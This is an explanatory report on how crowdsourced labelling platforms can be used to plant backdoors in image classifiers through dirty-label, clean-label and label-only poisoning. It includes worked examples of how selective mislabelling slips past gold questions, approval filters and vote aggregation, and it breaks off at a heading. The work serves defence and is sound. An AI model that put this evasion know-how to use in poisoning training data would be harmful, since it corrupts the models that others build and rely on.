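# Crowdsourced data labelling platforms as an attack surface for machine learning

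## How does a labelling platform work, and where can an attacker enter?

A labelling platform is a commercial service that sends a customer's images or text to paid workers, who label them, for example by marking a photograph as showing a truck or a comment as abusive. The customer then uses the labelled examples to train a machine learning model, which means adjusting the model until its answers match the labels, in the hope that it will also label new items correctly. The workers are mostly at home, are paid by the item or by the hour, and are rarely known to the customer.

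For two decades the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Jha, Hayase and Oh note in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that its workers labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, on which a generation of computer vision models was trained. The platform's openness also lets in attackers. Jha and colleagues argue that colluding workers could mislabel a dataset unnoticed, because honest workers also make mistakes and a deliberately false label looks much like one. They don't test this claim, and their experiments involve no labellers, but the worry is reasonable because a customer who buys labels has no correct ones to check them against.

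### One batch of photographs

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into fixed classes, on 50,000 photographs. It has chosen ten classes, including trucks and deer. The training set is the same size as that of CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures that researchers use for many of their poisoning experiments.

The company first takes the photographs itself, buys them, or copies them from the web. If it buys or copies them, someone else has already handled the files. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of public training datasets.

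The customer then uploads the photographs. On SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for running labelling jobs, this means putting them in Amazon's cloud storage and adding a manifest, a file that defines which items need a label, according to *Use input and output data* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm. This step doesn't require anyone to look at the photographs. The customer also writes guidelines, which the labeller reads on the same web page that shows the photograph and the ten possible answers. The customer decides whether the guidelines mention pictures that look tampered with.

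Then the customer chooses who will do the work. WS-DL's *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025), a walk-through by a university research group, lists the options Ground Truth offered at the time: the customer's own staff, a professional vendor vetted by Amazon, or the open crowd on Mechanical Turk. With a crowd, the customer relies on selection criteria, which are rules for who may take a job. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit that used Mechanical Turk, describes the standard criteria as an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 finished tasks. Several workers in the study who met both criteria labelled posts without reading them.

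A labeller sees a photograph, clicks a label such as "truck", and then sees the next photograph. The platform, or the customer's settings on it, determines which pictures each labeller sees and how many. These settings can be strict. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a project on image generators, required labellers to score at least 85% on an entry exam and limited them to 200 tasks a day. Anyone who answered in under a second risked a temporary block of at least 14 days. One task in ten was a gold question, an item with a known answer that tests the labeller.

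After the answers come in, the platform or the customer can run further checks. AWS's *Image Label Verification* describes one such check, a separate Ground Truth job type in which people review existing labels. If several people labelled each photograph, an aggregation step combines their answers into one label, in the simplest case by majority vote. With three labellers per photograph, 150,000 answers become 50,000 labels, and a label chosen by two votes to one can look exactly like a unanimous one.

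Some photographs may skip most of this process. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, Ground Truth offers automated labelling, in which a model selects the items that need a human. A person may never look at the rest.

Finally, the platform delivers a file that pairs each photograph with its label, and the customer trains a model on it. Training treats all 50,000 pairs alike, regardless of who took or labelled each photograph, so anything false still in the file becomes part of what the model learns.

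### A truck that becomes a deer

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A crude attacker can try to make the model bad at everything, but NIST notes that the usual performance measures generally expose such attacks.

A backdoor is harder to see. It is a hidden rule in the trained model that produces the attacker's chosen answer only when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is present. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a classifier recognises trucks correctly unless the picture has small patches in its four corners, in which case it answers "deer".

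Triggers vary widely in how visible they are. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used two. One is a faint wave that alters 951 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, each by at most 6 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The other alters only nine pixels, but by up to 199 steps. Triggers can also be physical objects, and NIST cites researchers who poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In every case, the attacker still has to get the trigger in front of the finished model after training, for example by putting the patches on a truck, or on a picture of it, and getting that picture to the model.

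Researchers judge a backdoor by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures *x* for which the trained model *f* gives the correct label *y*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In the example, this is the share of test trucks for which *f*(*T*(*x*)) = deer, where *T* is the operation that adds the trigger. An attacker wants high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because a model with poor clean accuracy may never be used.

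Dey and Islam trained a network on correct labels, and it got 92.6% of ordinary test pictures right and classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. After an attack that falsified 3% of the training labels, the same kind of network got 89.5% of ordinary pictures right and classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. A customer has only the second network, so they can't see the three-point drop in accuracy, and 89.5% looks like a normal result for a model of this sort.

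Dey and Islam point out that attack success rates don't start from zero, because a model trained on clean labels also makes mistakes. They call that model's rate the clean-label floor. It is 0.1% for trucks and deer but 6.1% for dogs and cats, which look more alike, so an "attack success" of 6% on dogs and cats would show no effect from the attack. The rate also depends on which pictures are tested. The figures above come only from trucks with the trigger, and a backdoor that has to work on pictures of every class is harder to build.

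Three sorts of poisoning can produce such a model, and they ask quite different things of the labelling step.

In a dirty-label attack, the tampered items also carry visibly wrong labels, such as "deer" on an image of a truck with patches in its corners. BadNets, which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, worked this way in 2017. An honest labeller will label the patched truck "truck", which undoes the attack. The attacker therefore needs to control both the image and its label.

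In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct to a person. The attacker adds the pattern to photographs of deer, the labellers correctly label them "deer", and the model may learn to associate the pattern with deer. NIST considers this the more realistic threat wherever labelling happens outside the training process. It gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared security service but anti-virus tools label them. However, clean-label attacks typically need more tampered items.

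In a label-only attack, the attacker falsifies some of the labels and leaves every photograph as the customer collected it. Some papers call this a "clean-image" attack. Jha and colleagues showed in the laboratory that it can plant a backdoor even though the trigger appears in no training picture. Many researchers had assumed that customers who controlled their own images were safe from backdoors. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities includes a "label limit", for attackers who can alter items but not labels, but it has no entry for attackers who can alter labels but not items.

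### Where an attacker can stand

Which of these attacks is open to somebody depends on where in the workflow they sit.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | What the attacker must get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of unlabelled items | Their own items, and any public part of the collection; normally no labels | The items, before upload | The customer's filtering of the collection; labellers who may give an unwanted label or report something odd |
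| Single labeller | The guidelines, the list of classes, and the items the platform sends, usually without other people's answers | Their own answers on those items | Selection criteria and any entry exam; gold questions; daily limits; honest labellers' answers to the same items |
| Group of colluding accounts | All the items that any of the accounts receives, and all of the group's answers | Several answers to the same item, if the platform happens to send it to several of the accounts | The same checks on every account; any search for duplicate identities; the platform's distribution of items |
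| Insider or intruder at the platform | Potentially the whole batch, every answer, the gold questions and the final file | Potentially any label, even after aggregation, and perhaps the items and guidelines too | The platform's access controls and logs; whatever the customer checks on delivery |

A supplier can mount only clean-label attacks unless it also controls some labellers, in which case it can mount dirty-label attacks too. Labellers are limited to label-only attacks. An insider could in principle mount any of the three.

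A single labeller would struggle to carry out an attack like the one by Jha and colleagues, in which a program chooses in advance which photographs should get false labels. About 1,000 false labels out of 50,000 are enough for that attack. Under a limit of 200 items a day, like the one in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, a labeller needs five days to label 1,000 photographs. If the platform assigns photographs at random, only about 20 of those will be among the 1,000 the program chose, and other labellers may still outvote the false answer on each one.

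Research papers don't always give the attacker powers that match the position they describe. Jha and colleagues write about colluding labellers, but in their main experiments the attacker knows every training image and can change any label. The attack still works with partial knowledge of the images, though less well. A group of accounts would have full knowledge if the images were public and the group had worked out which ones the customer was using. It still couldn't choose freely which labels to change, because the platform decides who labels which images. Someone inside the platform normally has both the knowledge and the free choice of labels. *P2P* (2025), a paper on defending language models, is more explicit about the attacker's access. In one of its scenarios, the customer hands the entire labelling job to the adversary.

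Much of the crowdsourcing research therefore makes assumptions closer to those of research on a compromised platform. Such a compromise is plausible. Mercor, one of the largest labelling firms, lost its work with Meta after a breach, as Dina reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

### The trade in late 2026

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The service had started in 2005 and paid workers a few cents a task, and Amazon's documents put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. That figure was not recent, and a data worker and organiser told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years. Amazon said only that the decision to close it resulted from an assessment. The company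 named no official replacement, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

Ground Truth still runs in a reduced form. AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, but existing customers can carry on as normal. Amazon withdrew crowd workers from new Ground Truth jobs on the day Mechanical Turk closed. That leaves the customer's own staff, or a vendor hired through Amazon's online marketplace. AWS's *Subscribe to vendor workforces* tells customers to look there for details such as how many workers a vendor has and what hours they keep.

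The money has moved to firms such as Scale AI, Mercor, Toloka and Prolific. Toloka, based in Amsterdam, started in 2014 as a platform for small tasks, much like Mechanical Turk, and now works mainly with specialists such as physicists, lawyers and software engineers. Scale AI's valuation passed $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on the industry. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

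The product has changed along with the sellers. For a long time, 硅星人 writes, "data outsourcing" meant tagging images and text. Buyers now want tasks for models to attempt, simulated environments to attempt them in, and verifiers that check whether the attempt succeeded. The buyers have also changed. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

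凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), also in Chinese, describes how a writer who appears under the name Katya joined such a firm. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers to them, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the output. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and managers referred only to "the client".

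### What carries over from Mechanical Turk

Much of the evidence about labellers and poisoned data comes from Mechanical Turk, or from papers written with it in mind, and it still has value after the platform's closure. Jha and colleagues, and Dey and Islam, measure attacks by altering a label file and training a network on it, so their results don't depend on who supplied the file. Findings about perception should also transfer fairly well. If people on Mechanical Turk overlooked a faint wave across a photograph, people at a vendor in 2026 will probably overlook it too, given the same screen and the same few seconds. Wherever customers buy image labels, a stranger still labels one item at a time, without seeing the rest of the dataset, for a customer who doesn't know the right answer.

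Findings that depend on who the workers were, or on how easily they got in, are much less reliable. The approval-rate filter that failed in *Brexit Means Brexit* was specific to one marketplace, and the study attributes the failure partly to customers' reluctance to reject bad work, because workers could retaliate on review sites. A background check and monitoring software should make it harder to run ten accounts than it was on Mechanical Turk, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Withholding the client's name also hinders an attacker, since a labeller who doesn't know whose model is being trained can't easily pick a victim. But projects at the newer firms can be small. On a job like Katya's, with a few hundred people, each contributes about a third of a percent of the data, in long written answers that leave far more room for tampering than a choice among ten classes.

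The studies also assume that a person is looking at the picture. That was already doubtful on Mechanical Turk itself in 2023, when Swiss researchers found that up to 46% of workers were using AI models to do their tasks, according to The Next Web. If a labeller gives the photograph to a model and copies its answer, an experiment on what people notice is weak evidence about whether a trigger would get through.

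## What do the default quality checks measure, and what do they miss?

Customers who buy labels don't have a full set of correct answers to compare them with, so quality checks judge labels indirectly, using a labeller's record, a few answers the customer already knows, or agreement between labellers. Platforms and customers developed these checks to deal with people who click without looking, programs that fill in forms, and people who can't do the task. Someone planting a backdoor through false labels, by contrast, looks carefully at every picture, knows the right answer, and deliberately gives a wrong one on a few chosen pictures.

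### What customers got without asking

Mechanical Turk gave customers very little quality checking by default. Any active worker could take any task unless the customer restricted it, according to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*. The customer could add up to ten selection criteria. The default was one worker per task, or "HIT", according to the *HIT* page of Amazon's technical reference. A customer who used the programming interface and changed nothing therefore got one label per photograph, from whoever took the task first. Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening workers in its *Participation Agreement*, which was still online in mid-2026. The agreement did forbid multiple accounts, shared accounts and scripts that stand in for human judgement, but such rules do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

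By default, Ground Truth's web console assigns three workers to each item for classifying images or text, and five for drawing boxes around objects, according to Amazon's *Annotation consolidation*. Those defaults stayed in place after the July 2026 cut-off for new customers. While the Mechanical Turk crowd was still available through Ground Truth, Amazon's published set-up steps covered price, time limits and the number of workers, but listed no option to select workers by approval rate or location. Ground Truth customers therefore got repeated labelling by default, but apparently could not choose which members of the crowd did it.

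CloudResearch used to help researchers recruit on Mechanical Turk. It now offers its own pool of participants and still takes new customers. In *Connect*, the company promises to screen every participant on every study using behavioural checks, detection of AI-written content, and device fingerprinting, which recognises a computer or phone by its technical traits. This is the company's own description, and it includes no error rates. The first two checks look for bots and inattention. Device fingerprinting is the most relevant to an attacker because it makes it harder for one person to pose as several.

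### Approval rate and past tasks

Mechanical Turk's main measure of a worker's reputation was the approval rate, the share of their work that customers approved rather than rejected. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines the rate as covering all the work a worker has submitted, but elsewhere Amazon described it as covering only work for the customer who sets the filter. Researchers use the broader definition.

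Amazon treated any worker with fewer than 100 submissions as having a 100% approval rate, because one rejection would otherwise change the figure too much. A filter of 95%, or even 99%, therefore admitted every new account unless the customer also required more than 100 approved tasks, as Amazon advised. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used the platform. Two-thirds set no requirement, nearly a quarter asked for about 95% approval, and only 8% set a minimum number of past tasks.

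Work could also be approved without anybody looking at it. According to Amazon, customers could set a review deadline of up to 30 days, after which any work they hadn't reviewed was approved automatically. They could set the deadline to zero, which approved everything on arrival, and Amazon's *HIT attributes* advised keeping it short so that workers got paid quickly.

Almost all workers kept a high approval rate, because customers rarely rejected their work. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that customers rejected just 0.5% of survey responses across 40 million tasks run through CloudResearch, and that 49% of the researchers using it had never rejected one. Several of the paper's authors worked for CloudResearch, which sold access to a vetted pool of workers as an alternative to relying on approval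 rates. The figures also come from social scientists, whose ethics boards often forbid withholding pay, and a company buying image labels may reject more. But each worker had a single approval rate across all customers, so lenient researchers would have inflated it for every customer who relied on it.

Shimoni and Axelrod tested the 95% approval filter in 2024. They recruited 1,331 American workers, some with no requirement, some with at least 95% approval and some from Amazon's premium pool. Each worker answered a questionnaire that repeated every item in different words and included checks such as "Calculate 17 − 12". Both groups outside the premium pool missed many of the checks and gave inconsistent answers. In a pilot, the strictest set of checks would have excluded 80–85% of workers outside the premium pool, with or without the 95% filter.

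Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". About 48% of unfiltered MTurk workers tended to answer both halves of a pair the same way, as did 43% of those with more than 500 tasks and over 95% approval. The figure was 1% on Connect and zero on Prolific, another platform popular with researchers. Those two samples had only 100 people each, but the gap is too wide for their size to matter.

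Labelling images is a different task from filling in a personality survey. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) tested labelling, though on text rather than images. In one task, workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. In the other, they scored how positive or negative short texts were. Kummerfeld split the workers into 15 groups of about 15 people by approval rate and number of past tasks. On the document task, fewer than a quarter of workers with approval below 99% reached an acceptable score, and workers below 99% also did worse on the sentiment task. Among workers above 99%, those with more experience did better on the document task, but on the sentiment task the least and most experienced both beat those in between. I wouldn't read much into how results varied with experience on either task, because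 the groups were so small.

 

In a follow-up that required at least 99% approval and 1,000 past tasks, 60 of 92 workers reached the acceptable score on the document task. A very high threshold can therefore be some indication of skill, at least for text, but in one study of triggered images, workers with 99% approval did little better than chance.

None of this shows a worker's intent. Customers who filter by approval assume that people will keep working as they have before, but an attacker can do honest work long enough to qualify. Kummerfeld found that customers commonly asked for 5,000 approved tasks, and estimated from workers' forum posts that this took almost 200 hours, or a little over two months at 20 hours a week. At the median wage he cites, $2.54 an hour, the attacker would have earned about $500. A strict filter also leaves fewer eligible workers, so each account can expect a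 larger share of the job. Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole platform with 99% approval and 1,000 tasks.

### Premium pools, location and entry tests

Amazon's premium pool consisted of "Masters", workers it had selected, using statistical models, for good performance over thousands of tasks. According to CloudResearch, customers paid an extra 5% to use them. The evidence on whether they were worth the extra money is mixed. In Shimoni and Axelrod's experiments, Masters almost never missed a check, though only 59 took part in the main experiment and 53 in the replication. Trenge and Griffith found in *Master Turkers* that Masters gave less reliable answers than other workers on two established questionnaires.

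Workers have told researchers that Amazon stopped awarding the Masters qualification in 2019. If so, the pool offered some accidental protection, because an attacker who arrived later couldn't qualify. It offered none against a Master who turned dishonest, because the models measured performance and did not measure motive.

Location filters are meant to select workers who know the language or the country. Mechanical Turk took a worker's location from the mailing address they gave when opening their account. In 2018 researchers noticed a wave of nonsense answers and blamed bots. Hauser and colleagues cite later work that traced many of these answers to people who were probably outside the United States and used virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from. Even a location check that nobody could evade would do little to stop attackers, who may live in the right country.

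An entry test measures skill directly. Customers on Mechanical Turk could attach a test with an answer key, and workers who passed got in without further review. According to Amazon, the ordinary web interface didn't support such tests, so customers had to use the programming interface. Kummerfeld mentions a test with three questions that required a score of at least 70%, so workers had to get all three right. If each question had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would pass one time in eight.

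Kummerfeld prefers a longer version, in which the customer pays a broad crowd to do a first task and invites back those who did it well. This gives much better evidence of skill, but a selective attacker also needs skill. To mislabel only the trucks with a certain feature, a labeller has to recognise both the trucks and the feature. A demanding test therefore excludes unskilled attackers and unskilled honest workers, but capable attackers can pass it.

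### Gold questions and time limits

Gold questions continue to test labellers after they have been admitted. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes them as the most common quality check in paid crowdsourcing. A good set has clear, objective answers, spreads them evenly over the possible choices, and looks like the rest of the work. It also has to be small, because experts usually write the answers and the customer pays labellers for work that adds nothing to the dataset. The check catches labellers who are careless or lack the necessary skill, and it relies on the assumption that those who answer the gold questions correctly also answer the others correctly.

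Suppose a labeller lies only on the 2% of images that have a chosen feature, and labels the rest correctly. The customer draws 50 gold questions at random from the same kind of images. Each has a 2% chance of showing the feature, so the labeller fails one on average, and the probability of failing none is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The comparison below is between this labeller and three honest but imperfect ones on a two-way choice. The pass marks are illustrative.

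| Labeller | Gold questions failed, on average | Chance of passing at 80% | Chance of passing at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 25 | About 0.001% | Practically zero |
| Looks at half the images and guesses the rest | 12.5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| Tries hard and is right 90% of the time | 5 | 99% | 62% |
| Lies on the chosen 2%, otherwise always right | 1 | Practically certain | 99.95% |

The check works for the first two. But with a pass mark of 90%, it rejects more than a third of the honest people who try hard and accepts nearly every liar. Raising the pass mark makes this worse.

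If a liar deliberately mislabels 2% of images and gets 90% of the others right, rather than all of them, their overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90%, or 88.2%, against 90% for an honest colleague. A score from 50 questions has a standard error of about four points, so it can't reliably detect a gap of 1.8 points.

The calculation also assumes that the chosen feature is as common in the gold set as in the batch. Customers choose gold questions for their clear answers, so the gold set may contain no unusual pictures, and an attacker who mislabels only those would fail no gold questions. A group of labellers can do even better by pooling what they see to work out which questions are gold, as Checco and colleagues showed. A customer who filled the gold set with pictures showing the attacker's chosen feature would catch the attacker at once, but would have to know the feature first.

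Time limits add little. Mechanical Turk's limit was a maximum, after which an abandoned task went to another worker. Customers who wanted to catch fast clickers had to set a minimum themselves. Kummerfeld, for instance, asked workers on a document task to check their answers if they tried to submit in under 75 seconds. Kay screened out anyone who took less than two seconds per item and applied other common checks for inattention, but the contradictory answers remained. Some workers say they do something else until the minimum has passed. An attacker can mislabel images at a normal pace, because clicking "deer" takes as long as clicking "truck".

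### Several labellers, and a second look

Repeated labelling handles honest mistakes well. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, then all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five labellers, this rises to 99.1%.

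The gain from majority voting depends on labellers' mistakes being independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A labeller who lies about chosen images breaks this assumption for those images. If one of the three labellers always lies about them, the majority is right only when both honest labellers are, which happens 81% of the time. The error rate on those images therefore rises from 2.8% to 19%.

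For classification, Ground Truth combines labellers' answers using a variant of expectation maximisation. It estimates the true class of each image from the answers, uses those estimates to work out how reliable each labeller is, and then alternates between the two steps, giving more weight to reliable labellers. Amazon presents this as an improvement on both single labels and majority voting. It should be an improvement when some labellers are careless, because their answers count for less.

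The method can give extra weight to a labeller who lies selectively. In its simplest form, with two equally common classes and one accuracy figure per labeller, a liar who is right 98% of the time casts a vote with odds of 49 to 1. Two honest labellers who are each right 90% of the time have combined odds of 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, and outvote the liar. If they are right only 85% of the time, their combined odds fall to about 32 to 1, and the liar outvotes them. Amazon doesn't specify on its documentation page which figures Ground Truth estimates for each worker, and a version that scored workers separately on each class would be harder to exploit.

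Against a clean-label attack, repetition has nothing to correct, because the honest labellers' unanimous vote is right.

A second person who reviews finished labels can catch a falsified label that got through the vote, but only if it is among the labels they check. Ground Truth has a job type for this, but reviewing all 50,000 labels means paying to have every photograph checked again, so a customer may well review only a sample. Suppose an attacker has falsified 1,000 labels and 2.8% of the rest are honest mistakes. A reviewer who checks 500 at random will find about 14 honest mistakes and 10 falsified labels. If the customer asked only for an error rate, the reviewer will report just under 5%, which may well be acceptable. The reviewer corrects the ten falsified labels, but about 990 remain in the file. If the customer had also asked for the errors to be sorted by type, the reviewer might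 have noticed that ten of them were trucks labelled "deer".

### Average accuracy and chosen errors

Gold questions, entry tests and sampled reviews all estimate the same quantity, the average accuracy of a labeller or a batch. Approval rates are a cruder stand-in for it. If the attacker's chosen images make up a share *q* of the batch, the average is

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on the other images + *q* × accuracy on the chosen images.

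With *q* at 2%, the last term contributes at most two percentage points. If every chosen image had a false label, a batch that would have been 97.2% accurate would still be about 95.3% accurate. Accuracy already varies by that much between batches when some have harder pictures or less clear guidelines.

Average accuracy can even rise when a liar joins the group. Suppose a group of three has two honest labellers, who are each right 90% of the time, and a liar who is always right except on the chosen images. On ordinary images, the majority is wrong only when both honest labellers are wrong, so it is right 99% of the time. On the chosen images, it is right only when both honest labellers are right, which happens 81% of the time. Overall, the group is right 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for three honest labellers, so a customer choosing by accuracy would pick the group with the liar.

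Whether false labels create a backdoor depends on which images carry them. An attacker can choose a thousand false labels that together teach a model a rule, while a thousand mistakes scattered over all ten classes give it no consistent pattern to learn. In Dey and Islam's attack, false labels on 3% of the training set were enough to create a backdoor. To detect such an attack from the labels, a customer would have to measure accuracy separately on the images the attacker chose, which only the attacker can identify.

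## How do labelling guidelines affect what labellers report?

Customers define what counts as a correct label in the labelling guidelines, and they need that definition before they can check labels. The guidelines and the answer form also limit what a labeller can report. If the form has ten buttons, one per class, a labeller who notices coloured patches in the corners of a truck photograph can click "truck" or a wrong class, but can't report the patches.

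### What guidelines contain

According to *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023), labelling guidelines typically contain class names with detailed definitions, synonyms, notes on borderline cases, and example images. The images show typical members of a class and some rarer ones, such as a three-wheeled motorbike.

A class definition can be narrower than the word's everyday meaning. In CIFAR-10, "truck" covers only big trucks, not pickups, according to Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026), which recruited labellers on Prolific, defined each of its 12 classes by one visual property that places it in a broader family and another that distinguishes it within that family.

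Customers tend to add rules for doubtful cases after labelling has begun. Chang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers bring confusing cases to the customer, who decides them and updates the guidelines. *Writing Instructions for Reviewers*, from the labelling service super.ai, says, for example, that a customer who gets wolves back labelled as dogs should add that only domestic dogs count. This process is good at finding pictures whose class confuses people. Patches in the corners of a truck picture probably wouldn't make anyone doubt that it shows a truck, so no one would have a reason to write a rule about them.

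Some guidelines let labellers reject a picture. Under the guidelines for CAM2, a Purdue University project, labellers mark an image "bad" if its quality is poor, for example because of heavy motion blur. Dim lighting doesn't count unless it makes objects unrecognisable. Because the mark is for pictures that are hard to see, a sharp photograph of a truck with a sticker on it would not qualify.

Adding text to the guidelines that asks labellers to watch for tampering may have little effect. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people mark medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some got a short text, some a longer one with counterexamples and uncommon cases, and some the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone brought no improvement. Adding pictures reduced severe errors (markings that scored zero) at all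 five labour providers, by a median of 34%. The type of labeller mattered even more, as the odds of a severe error under the same conditions were about a tenth as high for staff of professional labelling companies as for Mechanical Turk workers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people apply written rules. They showed 2,784 Prolific workers tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked "Is this correct?" Workers caught 82% of planted errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the written definitions, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. The experiment used only ten tables, and applying emissions accounting definitions is harder than spotting a sticker. Still, if labellers respond more to pictures than to text, a customer would do best to show them an example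 of the trigger, which few customers can do because most don't know what it looks like.

### One photograph, three forms

Suppose the patched truck reaches an honest labeller who notices the patches.

| Form | What the labeller reads | Honest answer | What the customer learns about the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Which of these ten classes does the picture show?" | Truck | Nothing |
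| Check of a proposed label | "Does this picture show a truck?" | Yes | Nothing |
| Choice with a report option | "Which class does the picture show? Tick here if the image looks altered." | Truck, with or without a tick | That something looked wrong, if the labeller ticks the box |

Without the report option, labellers who notice the patches submit the same answers as those who miss them. They could message the customer instead, but labellers paid per item lose earnings while they write, and they may mistake the patches for a watermark or a camera fault.

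None of the studies of guidelines and wording described here used triggered images, and ordinary labellers, unlike some research participants, are not told to look for poison. The effect of an "altered" box on a poisoned batch can therefore only be inferred, but two experiments suggest that its design would matter.

Beck and colleagues made half of their workers type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, and the researchers describe the tendency to avoid work as weak. Workers would probably tick an "altered" box less often if ticking it opened a compulsory description field.

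The wording of the question can matter more. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and rules for online comments. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each, and had 20 Mechanical Turk workers label each item in each of two conditions. In one condition, workers said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers then applied the rule. In the other, workers read the rule and judged whether the item broke it.

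Workers found fewer violations when the question was about violations. The two ways of asking gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The researchers used a 5% significance threshold for each item, so chance could explain the figure for comments but not the one for meals. Giving workers more context about the task's purpose didn't remove the difference. By analogy, "Are there coloured squares in the corners?" should get more yes answers than "Has somebody tampered with this picture?", because answering yes to the second question means making an accusation.

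### Is it a bird, or was the machine right?

Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, studied framing using pictures that people had picked for their difficulty. Ten entrants in an online contest searched Open Images, a public collection of about nine million images with machine-made labels, for pictures that an image classifier might get wrong. They found 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, covering 23 labels such as "bird", "canoe" and "nurse". The pairs were adversarial in that the entrants were trying to make models fail, but nobody had altered the images.

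Two separate pools of professional raters then judged the pairs. In the first pool, 41 people in the United States, India and Canada saw a picture and chose, for example, "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". Each pair got 19 ratings, and raters took 5.6 seconds per pair on average. In the second pool, 56 people in the United States and India saw the picture, the label and a machine-generated verdict on whether the label applied. They said whether the verdict was right and, if not, why. This pool gave 14 ratings to each of 8,326 pairs, which the researchers had selected because at least one model's output differed from the first pool's majority answer or the raters in the first pool had disagreed with each other.

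The researchers converted both sets of answers into judgements of whether the label fitted the picture, and called a result clear if at least 66% of raters agreed on yes or on no. The counts in the table cover the pairs that both pools judged.

| First pool: does the label fit? | Second pool: clear yes | Second pool: clear no | Second pool: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
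| Clear no | 9 | 845 | 614 |
| Unclear | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

35.8% of the pairs changed category, but only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. About half of the pairs that the first pool had left unclear became clear, and nearly a quarter of the clear ones became unclear. Seeing the machine's verdict did not consistently move labellers towards it. For one picture, 68% of the first pool accepted the label "lipstick", but only 29% of the second pool did after seeing that the machine had rejected it. For another, 63% of the first pool couldn't tell whether it showed a bird, but 93% of the second pool decided that it did, even though the machine had rejected that label.

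The change in wording can't explain the whole 35.8%. The two pools contained different people, and only the second had task-specific guidelines. Many of the pairs were also in the second task because the first pool had disagreed about them, so some would probably have moved to a clear answer if a new pool had answered the same question.

Locale also affected the answers. For one picture, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. The differences were smaller overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, American raters in the first pool scored 0.53 among themselves and 0.54 with Indian raters. Canadians scored 0.38 among themselves, but there were only five of them. In the second pool, agreement was 0.36 among Indian raters and 0.13 among Americans, so the question about the machine was associated with much lower agreement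 in both countries, especially the United States.

For poisoning, the answer options may matter more than the averages. When raters in the first pool could avoid a yes or no, "Unable to tell" was the most common answer for about a fifth of the pairs. But the same answer covers both an odd patch and a blurred bird. The second pool's form included "Image has quality issue", but only as a reason for the machine's mistake. A rater who thought the machine had correctly recognised a patched truck would have had to select "N/A".

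### Confirming a label and choosing one

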